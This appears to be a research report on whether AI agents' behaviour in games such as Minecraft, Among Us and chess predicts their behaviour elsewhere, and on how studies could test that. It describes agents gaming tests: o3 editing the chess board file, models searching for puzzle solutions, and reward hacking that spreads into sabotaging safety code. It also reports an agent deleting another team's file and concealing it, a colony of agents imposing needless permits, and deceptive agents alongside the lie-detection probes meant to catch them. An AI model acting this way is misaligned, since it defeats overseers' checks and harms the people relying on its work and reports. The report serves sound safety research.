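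In the other grid world, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It learns as it goes and never starts over. While it was still bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good, it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that an empty forest stayed empty, the agent's rewards never recovered. The world changed because the agent got better at its job, not because anyone altered it between training and test, and an agent in Minecraft could easily cause the same kind of change.

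Many of these examples were constructed deliberately, and Shah and colleagues say they therefore reveal little about how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. The partner-following agent is more informative because nobody designed it to fail, but it is still a single case that somebody noticed. Shah and colleagues would like researchers to take the features that stay fixed in training, vary them one at a time, and count how many lead to a wrong goal. Game worlds suit this well because changing a partner or moving a coin takes little work.

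A Minecraft project reported something similar, but its evidence is much less convincing. The group whose essay called Minecraft an ideal domain for studying such failures tried to retrain VPT to make an iron sword, with rewards for each material in turn. The agent either kept to its old habits or wandered about. The group suggested that the network was still pursuing a goal from its earlier training. Lack of practice seems a likelier explanation, because each stage of the retraining lasted only 10,000 game steps, or a little over eight minutes of play, in ten copies of the game. VPT had needed more than twenty years of play to learn to make a diamond pickaxe. Another of the group's agents, rewarded only for collecting items, never learned to eat or take shelter and kept dying. This result is believable, but the group gave no success rates or comparison, so it adds little to what is known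 about agents learning wrong goals.

Language models can pick up a wrong goal without any rewards. Shah and colleagues gave a large model called Gopher ten sample conversations in which it evaluated expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking the user for the two missing numbers. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Every sample had included a question to the user, so the model treated asking one as part of the task.

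### Filling a box with diamonds

In Andrzejewski's diamond experiment, the agent starts out with the right goal. He named a language-model agent "Diamond Maximizer" and told it to fill a marked-off part of a Minecraft world with diamonds and to stay inside it. The agent acted by typing game commands, mainly one that fills a box-shaped region with a chosen block.

The area ran from −50 to 50 in both horizontal directions and from −64 to 256 in height. Counting the blocks at both ends, that makes

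$$101 \times 101 \times 321 = 3{,}274{,}521$$

blocks. One command can fill at most 32,768, so the job takes at least

$$\frac{3{,}274{,}521}{32{,}768} \approx 99.9$$

or 100 commands. In practice it takes a few more, because each command has to fill a box. An agent that did three complete layers at a time would need 107. If it used cubes 32 blocks wide, the example given in its instructions, it would need 176.

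The agent therefore had to repeat nearly the same action many times while keeping track of where it had got to. Its harness made that difficult. The model's input always began with the instructions, but after them came only a record of its last ten actions and the word "Continue", with no picture of the world. Halfway through, it would have had no record of most of what it had filled.

The first attempts went wrong in a different way. The agent tried many commands to get more diamonds into the world, including summoning them, spawning chests of them and placing them on creatures. Some of these commands target every creature or object in the game, so they had effects outside the boundary even though the agent had been told where to stop. At one point the game crashed. At first, neither the agent nor the model that Andrzejewski later added to check on it recognised the problem. The agent seems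 to have misunderstood what the commands do rather than changed its goal, and telling it to use only the fill command mostly fixed the problem.

With the new instructions, the agent laid only diamond blocks for its first five to ten actions. It laid diamond ore at about action 14 and gold ore at action 22. Over the next twenty actions, it started building something like a castle from gold, glass and end stone. Andrzejewski says the first slip came at roughly the same point in several trials.

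### What caused the drift

Andrzejewski's explanation is that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it will eventually write "diamond ore" where "diamond block" was more likely. The slip then enters the record the model reads before its next action, which makes another slip more likely. He thinks this continues even as old actions drop out of the record, because each new slip has copied something from the last.

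That is a plausible account of how the drift grew, but it doesn't fit well with when it started. Suppose the chance of a first slip were the same at every action, and the average first slip came at action 14. Then about half of all runs would slip either within the first four actions or after the nineteenth. A slip that keeps arriving at about the same action suggests a more regular cause. (The chance of a slip could also rise as the run goes on, which would make the timing less scattered. Andrzejewski doesn't report how many trials there were or how much they varied.)

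One possible cause is the ten-action memory, which starts losing its oldest entries after the tenth action, shortly before the trouble began. The agent's instructions stayed in its input, but it could no longer tell which parts of the area were finished. Besides these instructions, it had only a list of ten similar commands and a request to continue. It might reasonably have concluded that the diamond blocks were done and that it should do something else.

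The wording of the instructions may also explain the first slip, at action 14. The instructions were to produce as many diamonds as possible, to use the agent's power "creatively", and to maximise diamonds in every way it could. They did not limit the count to diamond blocks. Diamond ore yields diamonds when a player mines it, so laying ore is a fair way to follow the instructions, though an inefficient one, since a block of ore normally gives one diamond and a diamond block can be turned back into nine. But no reading of the instructions covers gold ore or glass, so something else must explain action 22.

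An experiment could easily separate these explanations. Researchers could run the agent with a ten-action record and with a complete one, testing each with both the original wording and an instruction to use only diamond blocks. A program could count the wrong blocks from the commands. If the drift disappeared with the complete record, the memory would be the cause. If the drift still occurred but started later, the model's own errors would be a more likely cause.

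### Why the fix worked

To stop the drift, Andrzejewski added another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no memory of earlier checks. It periodically checked the agent's actions and reminded the agent of its goal when it deviated. The agent went from completing the task in none of five attempts to completing it in all five, and it left its surroundings alone. The method worked with several models as the agent, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

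Although the sample is small, luck is unlikely to explain why all five attempts with the fix succeeded and all five without it failed. If five of the ten attempts were going to succeed regardless of the fix, the chance that they would all be the ones with the fix is 1 in 252.

The cause of the difference is much harder to identify, because Andrzejewski rewrote the instructions and also restricted the commands between the first and final simulations he compares. Rewriting the instructions can't have been enough by itself, because the drift appeared afterwards. Nobody ran the checker with the original instructions, so we don't know whether it would have been enough by itself.

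The checker may also have helped without being good at detecting drift. Andrzejewski writes that it eliminated the drift, but also that it "struggled to recognize subtle goal drift". Both can be true if the agent stayed on task because it was regularly reminded of its goal. A timer that repeated the instructions every ten actions would take almost no compute. If it worked as well as the checker, developers would have less reason to trust a model to notice when an agent drifts.

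Andrzejewski considered goal drift a new kind of failure. Researchers have since measured it outside games too, and his experiment is best read as an early observation of it in old models. The experiment's weaknesses come mostly from its harness, which current agents don't share. A coding agent today would probably write a short loop to fill the whole area in a single run.

### Fifty agents in one colony

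*Agents in Games* (2026), by the startup investor Y Combinator, describes a study run with Olam Labs, a company that builds worlds for testing groups of agents. The study placed a colony of 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in a Minecraft survival world for three hours with one instruction, "Build a thriving civilization." Each agent could write and run scripts, send private messages, look up the others in a directory, and use a shared computer for notes and plans.

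Within 90 seconds, the colony's fifty agents had cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. They then needed wood, and the colony's plan soon included instructions for everyone to protect saplings and look for trees further away. The trees ran out because all fifty agents did something sensible for a new player at the same time, whereas the agent that cleared its forest in Shah and colleagues' grid world had learned to chop too eagerly.

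An agent called Ada became the leader, apparently because its name came first in the directory. Other agents wrote to it for approval, and it drew up the settlement plan. This may be the study's most useful observation, because nobody meant the order of the list to decide who was in charge, and a company setting up a team of agents might not think about the order either. Shuffling the directory in a second run would show whether the order was the cause.

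On the first night, Rafe was mining coal when a zombie chased and killed it. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton at a quarry, made fertiliser from the skeleton's bones, and took it to the farm, where a spider killed Vera. Of the 34 deaths in the run, 22 came in the first 20 minutes. After that, the agents spent their nights crowded into shelters and dropped many of their more ambitious projects.

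The colony's 50 agents died about once per 45 minutes of combined playing time in the first 20 minutes, and once per 11 hours afterwards. The Gemini agents in Faldor and colleagues' run died about once per 11 minutes of play and kept returning to danger. But they had to kill a dragon, while the colony only had to thrive, so the difference in death rates doesn't show that one model is more inclined to take risks than the other.

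Y Combinator interprets the change as growing risk aversion, and finds it odd because dying had such minor consequences. An agent that died lost what it was carrying, came back to life, and was recorded in a shared file called the death log. The caution does seem out of proportion. In the standard game, a player who dies also comes back with full health and a full hunger bar, so dying would have been the quickest way for a starving agent carrying nothing to relieve its hunger.

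But the deaths may not have been the main reason for the caution. After the third night, Ada ordered the others to stop optional digging, building and distant scouting and to wait in closed, lit shelters for short tasks. The memo with this order gives hunger as the reason. Digging and running use up food in Minecraft, and a hungry player stops healing, so resting was a reasonable way to save food. Researchers could repeat the run with plenty of food, or without the death log, to find out whether the caution came from the first night, the food shortage, or both.

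The huddling also isn't evidence that the model wants to avoid being shut down. Dying in the game didn't stop the agent from running, and following its instruction gave it some reason to stay alive, since a colony where people keep dying is hardly thriving.

### Rationing and permits

The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or one per agent every minute and a half, far more than the Gemini players sent.

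Many of the colony's messages were about food. An agent called Ines kept a list of who was hungry and approved withdrawals. About an hour into the run, it let Lorcan take one cooked cod from a particular chest, on condition that Lorcan eat it at once and then report its hunger. The colony also had written rules, permits and appointed operators. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), four agents spent eleven minutes deciding who alone could fertilise a single wheat field.

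Some of this was sensible. In a memo, Ada warned Ines not to mark anyone as fed until Ines had checked what they were carrying and whether they had eaten, because the tool's report of who had picked up an item wasn't enough. The Gemini player auratian learned the same lesson from its false announcement. The colony had also wasted effort when several agents did the same job, and a permit is one way to prevent that.

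It is unclear whether the rules did the colony more good than harm, because there was no second colony with fewer rules to compare it with. The colony never got past its food shortage. Time spent on paperwork may have caused the shortage, or the agents may have turned to paperwork in response to it. Fifty agents starting in the same place, with only a few wheat plants nearby, would have had trouble finding enough food even without the rules.

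The published account contains no report of agents in the colony stealing or lying, and they failed at being useful more than at being safe. They added approvals and logs on their own and apparently found it hard to stop. This still matters for safety because people who want a team of agents to be careful will be tempted to add the same things.

### GPT against Claude

The study also set GPT-6.1 Sol against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In one contest, teams of ten agents played Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which players can come back to life only while their team's bed is intact. 快科技 reports that the GPT team attacked more and used more complicated tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended.

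At one point, a faulty tool kept the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents worked out what was wrong and told each other how to get around it. Some of the Claude agents decided the blocks couldn't be broken and gave up.

Finding a workaround is better play in a game, but whether it is safe depends on why the blocks wouldn't break. If an administrator had protected them on purpose, giving up would be the right response, and an agent that found a workaround and shared it with nine teammates would be a safety concern. The incident doesn't show what either model would do in that case, because the obstacle was a fault. A better test would use the same blocks twice, once with a broken tool and once with a notice that they are off limits. A model that works around the fault but obeys the notice is more useful than one that gives up both times, and no less safe.

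The other contest was in Mindustry, a strategy game in which players build factories and defend them. It has a winner and a loser, so it is much less open-ended than Minecraft. A team of 50 GPT agents won six of seven matches against 50 Claude agents. The researchers compared the GPT agents to a swarm that split the work into tiny tasks and exchanged messages constantly. The Claude agents seemed to them more like a group with a single leader that reached agreement fairly democratically. The researchers concluded that the swarm's approach wins more reliably when a game demands fast reactions.

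The score is suggestive, but seven matches are not many. If the two sides were equally good, one of them would still win at least six of the seven about one time in eight. Having 100 agents in each match adds little evidence, because they were all playing the same match and influencing each other.

Even a longer series wouldn't show that organisation decided the result, because the two models differ in many other ways, such as how quickly they respond and how well they know the game. To test organisation, researchers could tell the Claude agents to divide the work as the GPT agents did, or give the GPT agents a leader. The researchers themselves propose mixing the two models and changing the size of the groups. The score also measures task success, not how easily a person could supervise the agents. A swarm that wins more often might be harder to supervise, since a person would have many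 more messages to read.

### Controlled experiments and single runs

Of the six main findings from these 3D and strategy games, only the partner-following result comes from a controlled experiment, in which the researchers kept the agent the same and changed its partner. The diamond agent's drift, its improvement from none of five to five of five, and the Mindustry score all have some repetition, but nobody isolated their causes. The colony was a single run, and the broken tool in Bed Wars was a single incident. Shah and colleagues' grid-world comparison of short and long training rounds was also controlled, but it used a much simpler world.

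The best-designed experiments used small agents trained from scratch. The agents most like those that companies deploy have appeared mainly in demonstrations, partly because of cost. Retraining a small agent with one thing changed is easy, whereas running a colony takes 50 copies of a leading model for three hours. But the colony's harness is open source, and experiments with smaller colonies would be cheaper to repeat.

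Y Combinator has already started another colony, with 25 agents running on GPT-6.1 Terra. Because both the model and the number of agents have changed, it will be hard to know which change was responsible if the new colony turns out less cautious. Several runs with the original model and half as many agents would make it easier to tell.

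## Whether conduct in a game predicts conduct outside it

Even if further runs showed that the Minecraft colony's caution is typical of GPT-6.1 Sol, a company that wanted a team of these agents to manage its warehouse would still need to know whether they would be as cautious there.

Three things might carry over from a game to other settings. An agent may keep its skills, such as navigating an unfamiliar place. Types of failure seen in games, such as goal drift, may also occur elsewhere. And a model that misbehaves more often than others in a game may also do so outside it. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, someone who learned to drive in a simulator may steer well on a real road and make some of the same mistakes, but speed much less often because a real crash could injure them.

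### Skills

The best evidence about skills comes from Google DeepMind's trials of SIMA 2 in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D worlds from text or an image. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research worlds, but it could find its way to particular places and objects in realistic streets and landscapes. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game it had never trained on, with a person giving it instructions. It had to clear away slime with a suction tool unlike anything in its training games, and it worked out from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it should hold down the left mouse button to use it.

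Google DeepMind calls its trials of SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds a proof of concept. It assessed them qualitatively and reported no success rate. SIMA 2 did best at tasks that mainly involved walking to something. Practice in generated cities often raised its scores by 25 points or more, but Gemini gave those scores.

The generated streets also only look real. SIMA 2 still moved around them with a keyboard and mouse, and there were no people it could harm. The trials therefore suggest that navigation carries over to new surroundings, but they are weak evidence about robots and no evidence about conduct, such as whether an agent would walk through someone's garden to reach a red mushroom.

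### Goal drift outside Minecraft

There is better evidence that types of failure carry over. Andrzejewski's diamond agent showed goal drift, and Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, also found it in a simulated investment fund. The second finding matters because the diamond agent had an unusual harness, so its drift could have been specific to that experiment.

The agent managed the fund's shares and had one main goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, it then received emails and news articles that favoured profit instead, though none contained an order to change its goal. In others, its instructions were to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions.

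Arike and colleagues measured drift from what the agent bought, not from what it said about its goal. Let φ<sub>b</sub> be the share of its available money that it put into the right companies in an ordinary run, and φ<sub>e</sub> the share in a run with pressure or a temporary goal. The drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

All four models in the study drifted to some extent. When their instructions were simply to maximise profits, their scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that profit was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. This wording was less effective when the agents had to switch goals, and most of them had trouble returning to their original goal after a long spell of pursuing profit. They were especially bad at selling the polluting shares they already held. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however,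 drifted only minimally after 64 rounds of profit-seeking.

The researchers also tried to find the cause of the drift. They first replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This caused little drift, so the agents weren't simply forgetting much earlier instructions. They then replaced the agents' own earlier replies with nonsense, and the more nonsense there was, the more the agents drifted. This supports Andrzejewski's idea that an agent copies patterns from its own record, although Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive.

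Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None drifted appreciably during 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, several of them continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Inherited drift could matter for teams such as the Gemini players, who relied on notes their teammates had written.

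Menon and colleagues then ran similar tests in a simulated emergency department, where the agent's goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and the pressure was to put the sickest first. The models recovered much better there after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably. GPT-5 mini, however, had more trouble switching goals in the hospital than in the fund. The same type of failure appeared in both settings, but a model's result in one was a poor guide to its result in the other. The hospital tests had only five runs each, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They could also come from the fund's larger choice of actions, the length of the runs, or the models' own leanings about who deserves treatment.

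A drift score doesn't measure harm, either. An agent that drifts in the hospital starts treating the sickest patients first, which most people would prefer.

### Detecting lies in Among Us

Researchers have also tested whether a lie detector developed on one kind of text works in the game Among Us. Most players are Crewmates, who do simple jobs around a map. A few are Impostors, who try to kill the Crewmates without anyone finding out. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone.

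In 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play a text version of the game. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), one of their methods for detecting deception was the linear probe, a simple formula that turns a network's internal activity into a score. They trained probes on text from outside the game, including examples in which the model was instructed to be dishonest, and then applied them to the game. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive statement higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

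This result is encouraging because the probes were not trained on the game. But Impostors tell most of the lies in Among Us, so a probe could score well by detecting which players are Impostors instead of which statements are false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a collection of game statements that could help separate these explanations, because it includes true statements by Impostors and lies by Crewmates. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had to instruct models to produce all 1,616 Crewmate lies. The collection also excludes statements that mislead without being false. *Lies We Can See* reports that language models in Among Us deceive mostly by being evasive, so the collection lacks much of what a monitor would need to catch.

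Later studies are less encouraging about whether probes work in unfamiliar settings:

- In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), most of the probes were perfect or nearly so on familiar data. On two unfamiliar sets combined, the best reached only 0.722, and role-play was the harder of the two. A probe on a larger model scored 0.964 on the same role-play data, so the size of the model may matter.
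- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that detectors often fail when a model plays a character who asserts false things, which is close to what an Impostor does.
- *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 for false statements by agents using tools. When the researchers set it to raise false alarms on only 1% of harmless turns, it caught just 18.9% of the cases.

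People therefore need to test a detector in each setting where they plan to use it. Even if it works both in a game and in an office, the model may lie more often in one than in the other.

### Acts that a game permits

How often a model will misbehave is harder to predict, partly because games allow conduct that would be misbehavior elsewhere. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also uses Among Us, the Impostors' assigned goal is to eliminate Crewmates and avoid detection, so an Impostor that always told the truth would be ignoring its instructions. Similarly, the GPT team that attacked more than the Claude team in Bed Wars was playing the game as intended, so its attacks are very weak evidence about which model would be more aggressive at work.

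Cheating at a game is more informative about conduct outside it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The rules of chess don't allow a player to rewrite the position, so these hacks resemble misconduct outside a game much more closely than an Impostor's lie does.

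Ward connects the chess results with later incidents in which AI agents harmed real companies. The resemblance is worth taking seriously, but he drew the connection after the incidents, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them from the chess results.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, comes closer to a proper comparison by testing several models on a version of the chess test and on other scenarios. Across the scenarios, o3 cheated by far the most, often even when its instructions forbade it, and o1-preview came next. This suggests that some models are more inclined to cheat in general. But small changes in wording changed the results considerably, so a difference between a game and an office task could come from the phrasing of the instructions.

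### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it acts. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their agents' transcripts and suggest it may be one reason some models given contradictory goals followed the latest message instead of their original instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

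A model can easily recognise Minecraft from its blocks, monsters and commands. It may then behave better than usual because it treats the game as monitored, or worse because nobody can really get hurt. Researchers can't tell from the game alone which is happening, and the effect could differ between models.

Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an incident reported by Anthropic in which a Claude model continued to attack real targets because it reasoned that they were simulated. If a model behaves worse in simulations, its bad conduct in a game could predict what it will do when it makes this mistake.

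### Testing an explicit rule

A researcher testing whether an agent obeys an explicit rule may not need to hide that the world is a game. If an agent is told to take nothing from chests with red signs and takes something from one, it has broken the rule whatever it believes about the world it is in. Explicit instructions also remove most of the doubt about what the game permits.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar standard for its own tests. It counts a model as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

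A test can reveal cheating even when its rules are explicit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles that were plainly tests. Most of the models cheated, some by searching the web for published solutions. The strictest instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating. For four models, an instruction not to cheat led to more cheating.

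The results are more useful when an agent breaks a rule than when it obeys one. Breaking a clear rule in Minecraft shows that a model sometimes ignores clear rules, but obeying it could mean either that the model respects rules or that it recognised a test and expected someone to check. Testing explicit rules also can't show how an agent behaves when nobody has thought to forbid something, and a world with so many possible actions was originally chosen to study that behaviour.

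### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

Developers use games to train models as well as to test finished ones. Games sometimes reward exploits, as when XLand's agent collected points by repeatedly dropping a sphere. A model that learns such exploits in a game might become more inclined to cheat at other tasks.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to broader misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat and also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code for safety research. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat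 in training went on to more serious misconduct.

Khursheed and colleagues found a narrower effect in November 2026. They used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, and rewarded it for passing coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on another set based on larger software projects, and on short writing tasks with a loophole in the scoring.

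They also trained the model to answer harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82%, but harmful answers to similar requests written as scenes in a story barely increased. The limited spread was partly by design, because the training penalised harmful answers to plainly worded requests. Still, it shows that a bad habit can depend heavily on how a task is presented. A habit learned in a game might therefore not appear outside it, and a test in a game might miss a habit that appears only in office work.

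Some copies of the model learned to cheat on the coding tasks even though they had earlier been trained to follow a set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. In the maths experiment, 92% of these copies' harmful answers came after reasoning that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without the rules. In one case the model reasoned that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". An agent in a game can excuse its conduct even more easily, by reasoning that what it does there isn't real.

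MacDiarmid et al. and Khursheed et al. rewarded cheating in coding tasks, not in games, so it is unknown whether exploits learned in a game spread in the same way. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same Minecraft task, with a loophole in only one copy's version, and then giving both the same coding tests. If the copy trained with the loophole cheated more, developers would have a reason to close even harmless loopholes in games.

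### Comparing the same models inside and outside a game

The results of existing safety tests are not very consistent with each other, which gives some reason to doubt that a model's conduct in a game predicts its conduct elsewhere. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the opposing view that cheating on unimportant tasks is a warning about more important ones.

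Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked twelve models on four sets of agent safety tests and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25. However, the tests covered different risks, such as carrying out harmful requests and obeying instructions hidden in a web page. A model may be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at ignoring hidden instructions, so the disagreement doesn't show that the same temptation has different effects in different settings.

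To settle that question, researchers would have to give the same models matched opportunities to misbehave inside and outside a game, and compare how often each model does so. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, offers a starting point, with cheating rates for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes three kinds of cheating that these tests cover. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

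Each kind of cheating has a plausible counterpart in Minecraft. These pairs are only illustrations:

| Kind of cheating | Outside the game | In Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the scorer | Make a program pass its tests, when the agent can edit the tests | Deliver 64 bundles of wheat to light a lamp, when the agent can reach the lamp's switch |
| Reaching the goal in a way that undermines it | Free up shared storage, when the largest file belongs to another team | Free up a shared storehouse, when the fullest chest belongs to another player |
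| Crossing a boundary | Solve a puzzle without searching the web, when the solution is online | Find iron without leaving a fenced area, when there is plenty just outside |

The models should act through code in both settings, with the same harness and the same general instructions. An agent such as SIMA 2 would be unsuitable because its training for games may have changed its behavior. Each task should have a version with no temptation, to separate cheating from incompetence. *DecepEval* (2026) uses this method for deception, with neutral and tempting versions of 1,532 cases. Each task should also be run with and without an explicit rule against the shortcut, in several wordings.

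Programs could do most of the scoring. The Minecraft server would record which agents opened the chest or crossed the fence. Outside the game, researchers could plant shortcuts that leave a trace when an agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this with coding and command-line tasks. A person or a judge model would still have to read the agents' reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test.

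Researchers could use Gray Swan's published rates instead of running their own tests outside the game. But Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to prevent them from ending up in training data, so outsiders can't build exact in-game counterparts without its help. Models may also behave differently in Gray Swan's tests because they recognise that they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, and it isn't clear how much of this comes from recognising evaluations.

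### How many models the study would need

This table sets the published rates of five models beside two invented sets of results from a game:

| Model | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests | Invented game result A | Invented game result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 12% | 12% |

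Result A puts the models in the same order as Gray Swan's tests, while result B swaps the two best. A common measure of how well two orders agree is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for result A and 0.9 for result B, so both look like strong evidence that the game predicts conduct elsewhere.

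But five models can come in only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. If the game were useless as a predictor, each order would be equally likely. The usual two-sided test counts results at least this extreme in either direction, so for result A it counts the perfect match and the exact reverse:

$$\frac{2}{120} \approx 1.7\%$$

That is below the usual threshold of 5%. For result B, the test must also count the four orders that differ from a perfect match by one swap of neighbours, along with their reverses:

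$$\frac{10}{120} \approx 8.3\%$$

So with five models, only a perfect match is good enough, and a single swap between two models with similar rates is enough to spoil it. (If the researchers had committed themselves beforehand to looking only for a positive relationship, result B would just pass, at 4.2%.)

A correlation would need to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant with ten models, or about 0.45 with all 20 in Gray Swan's tests. But if the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Models from the same company may also behave similarly because they share training methods. InternetUA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, so a game that only separated those two companies' models from the rest would appear to predict the ranking quite well. Researchers should therefore also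 check whether the game predicts the order of models from the same company.

Each model needs many runs as well, because the best ones rarely cheat. Researchers would need roughly 340 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling one that cheats 0.8% of the time from one that cheats 4.1% of the time. Repeating the same few scenarios would be less useful than writing new ones, since a model that resists a temptation once will probably resist it again. With many matched pairs of scenarios, researchers could also see which temptations in the game predict conduct outside it. For example, models might treat a neighbour's chest much as they treat another team's files, but pay less attention to a fence than to a ban on searching the web.

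Even if models ranked in exactly the same order inside and outside the game, a company couldn't tell from the ranking what rate to expect outside it. In result A, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in 12% of the game runs, but its rate in Gray Swan's tests is 62.8%. Researchers would have to estimate the relationship between the two rates using some of the models, predict the other models' outside rates from their game results alone, and check those predictions outside the game.
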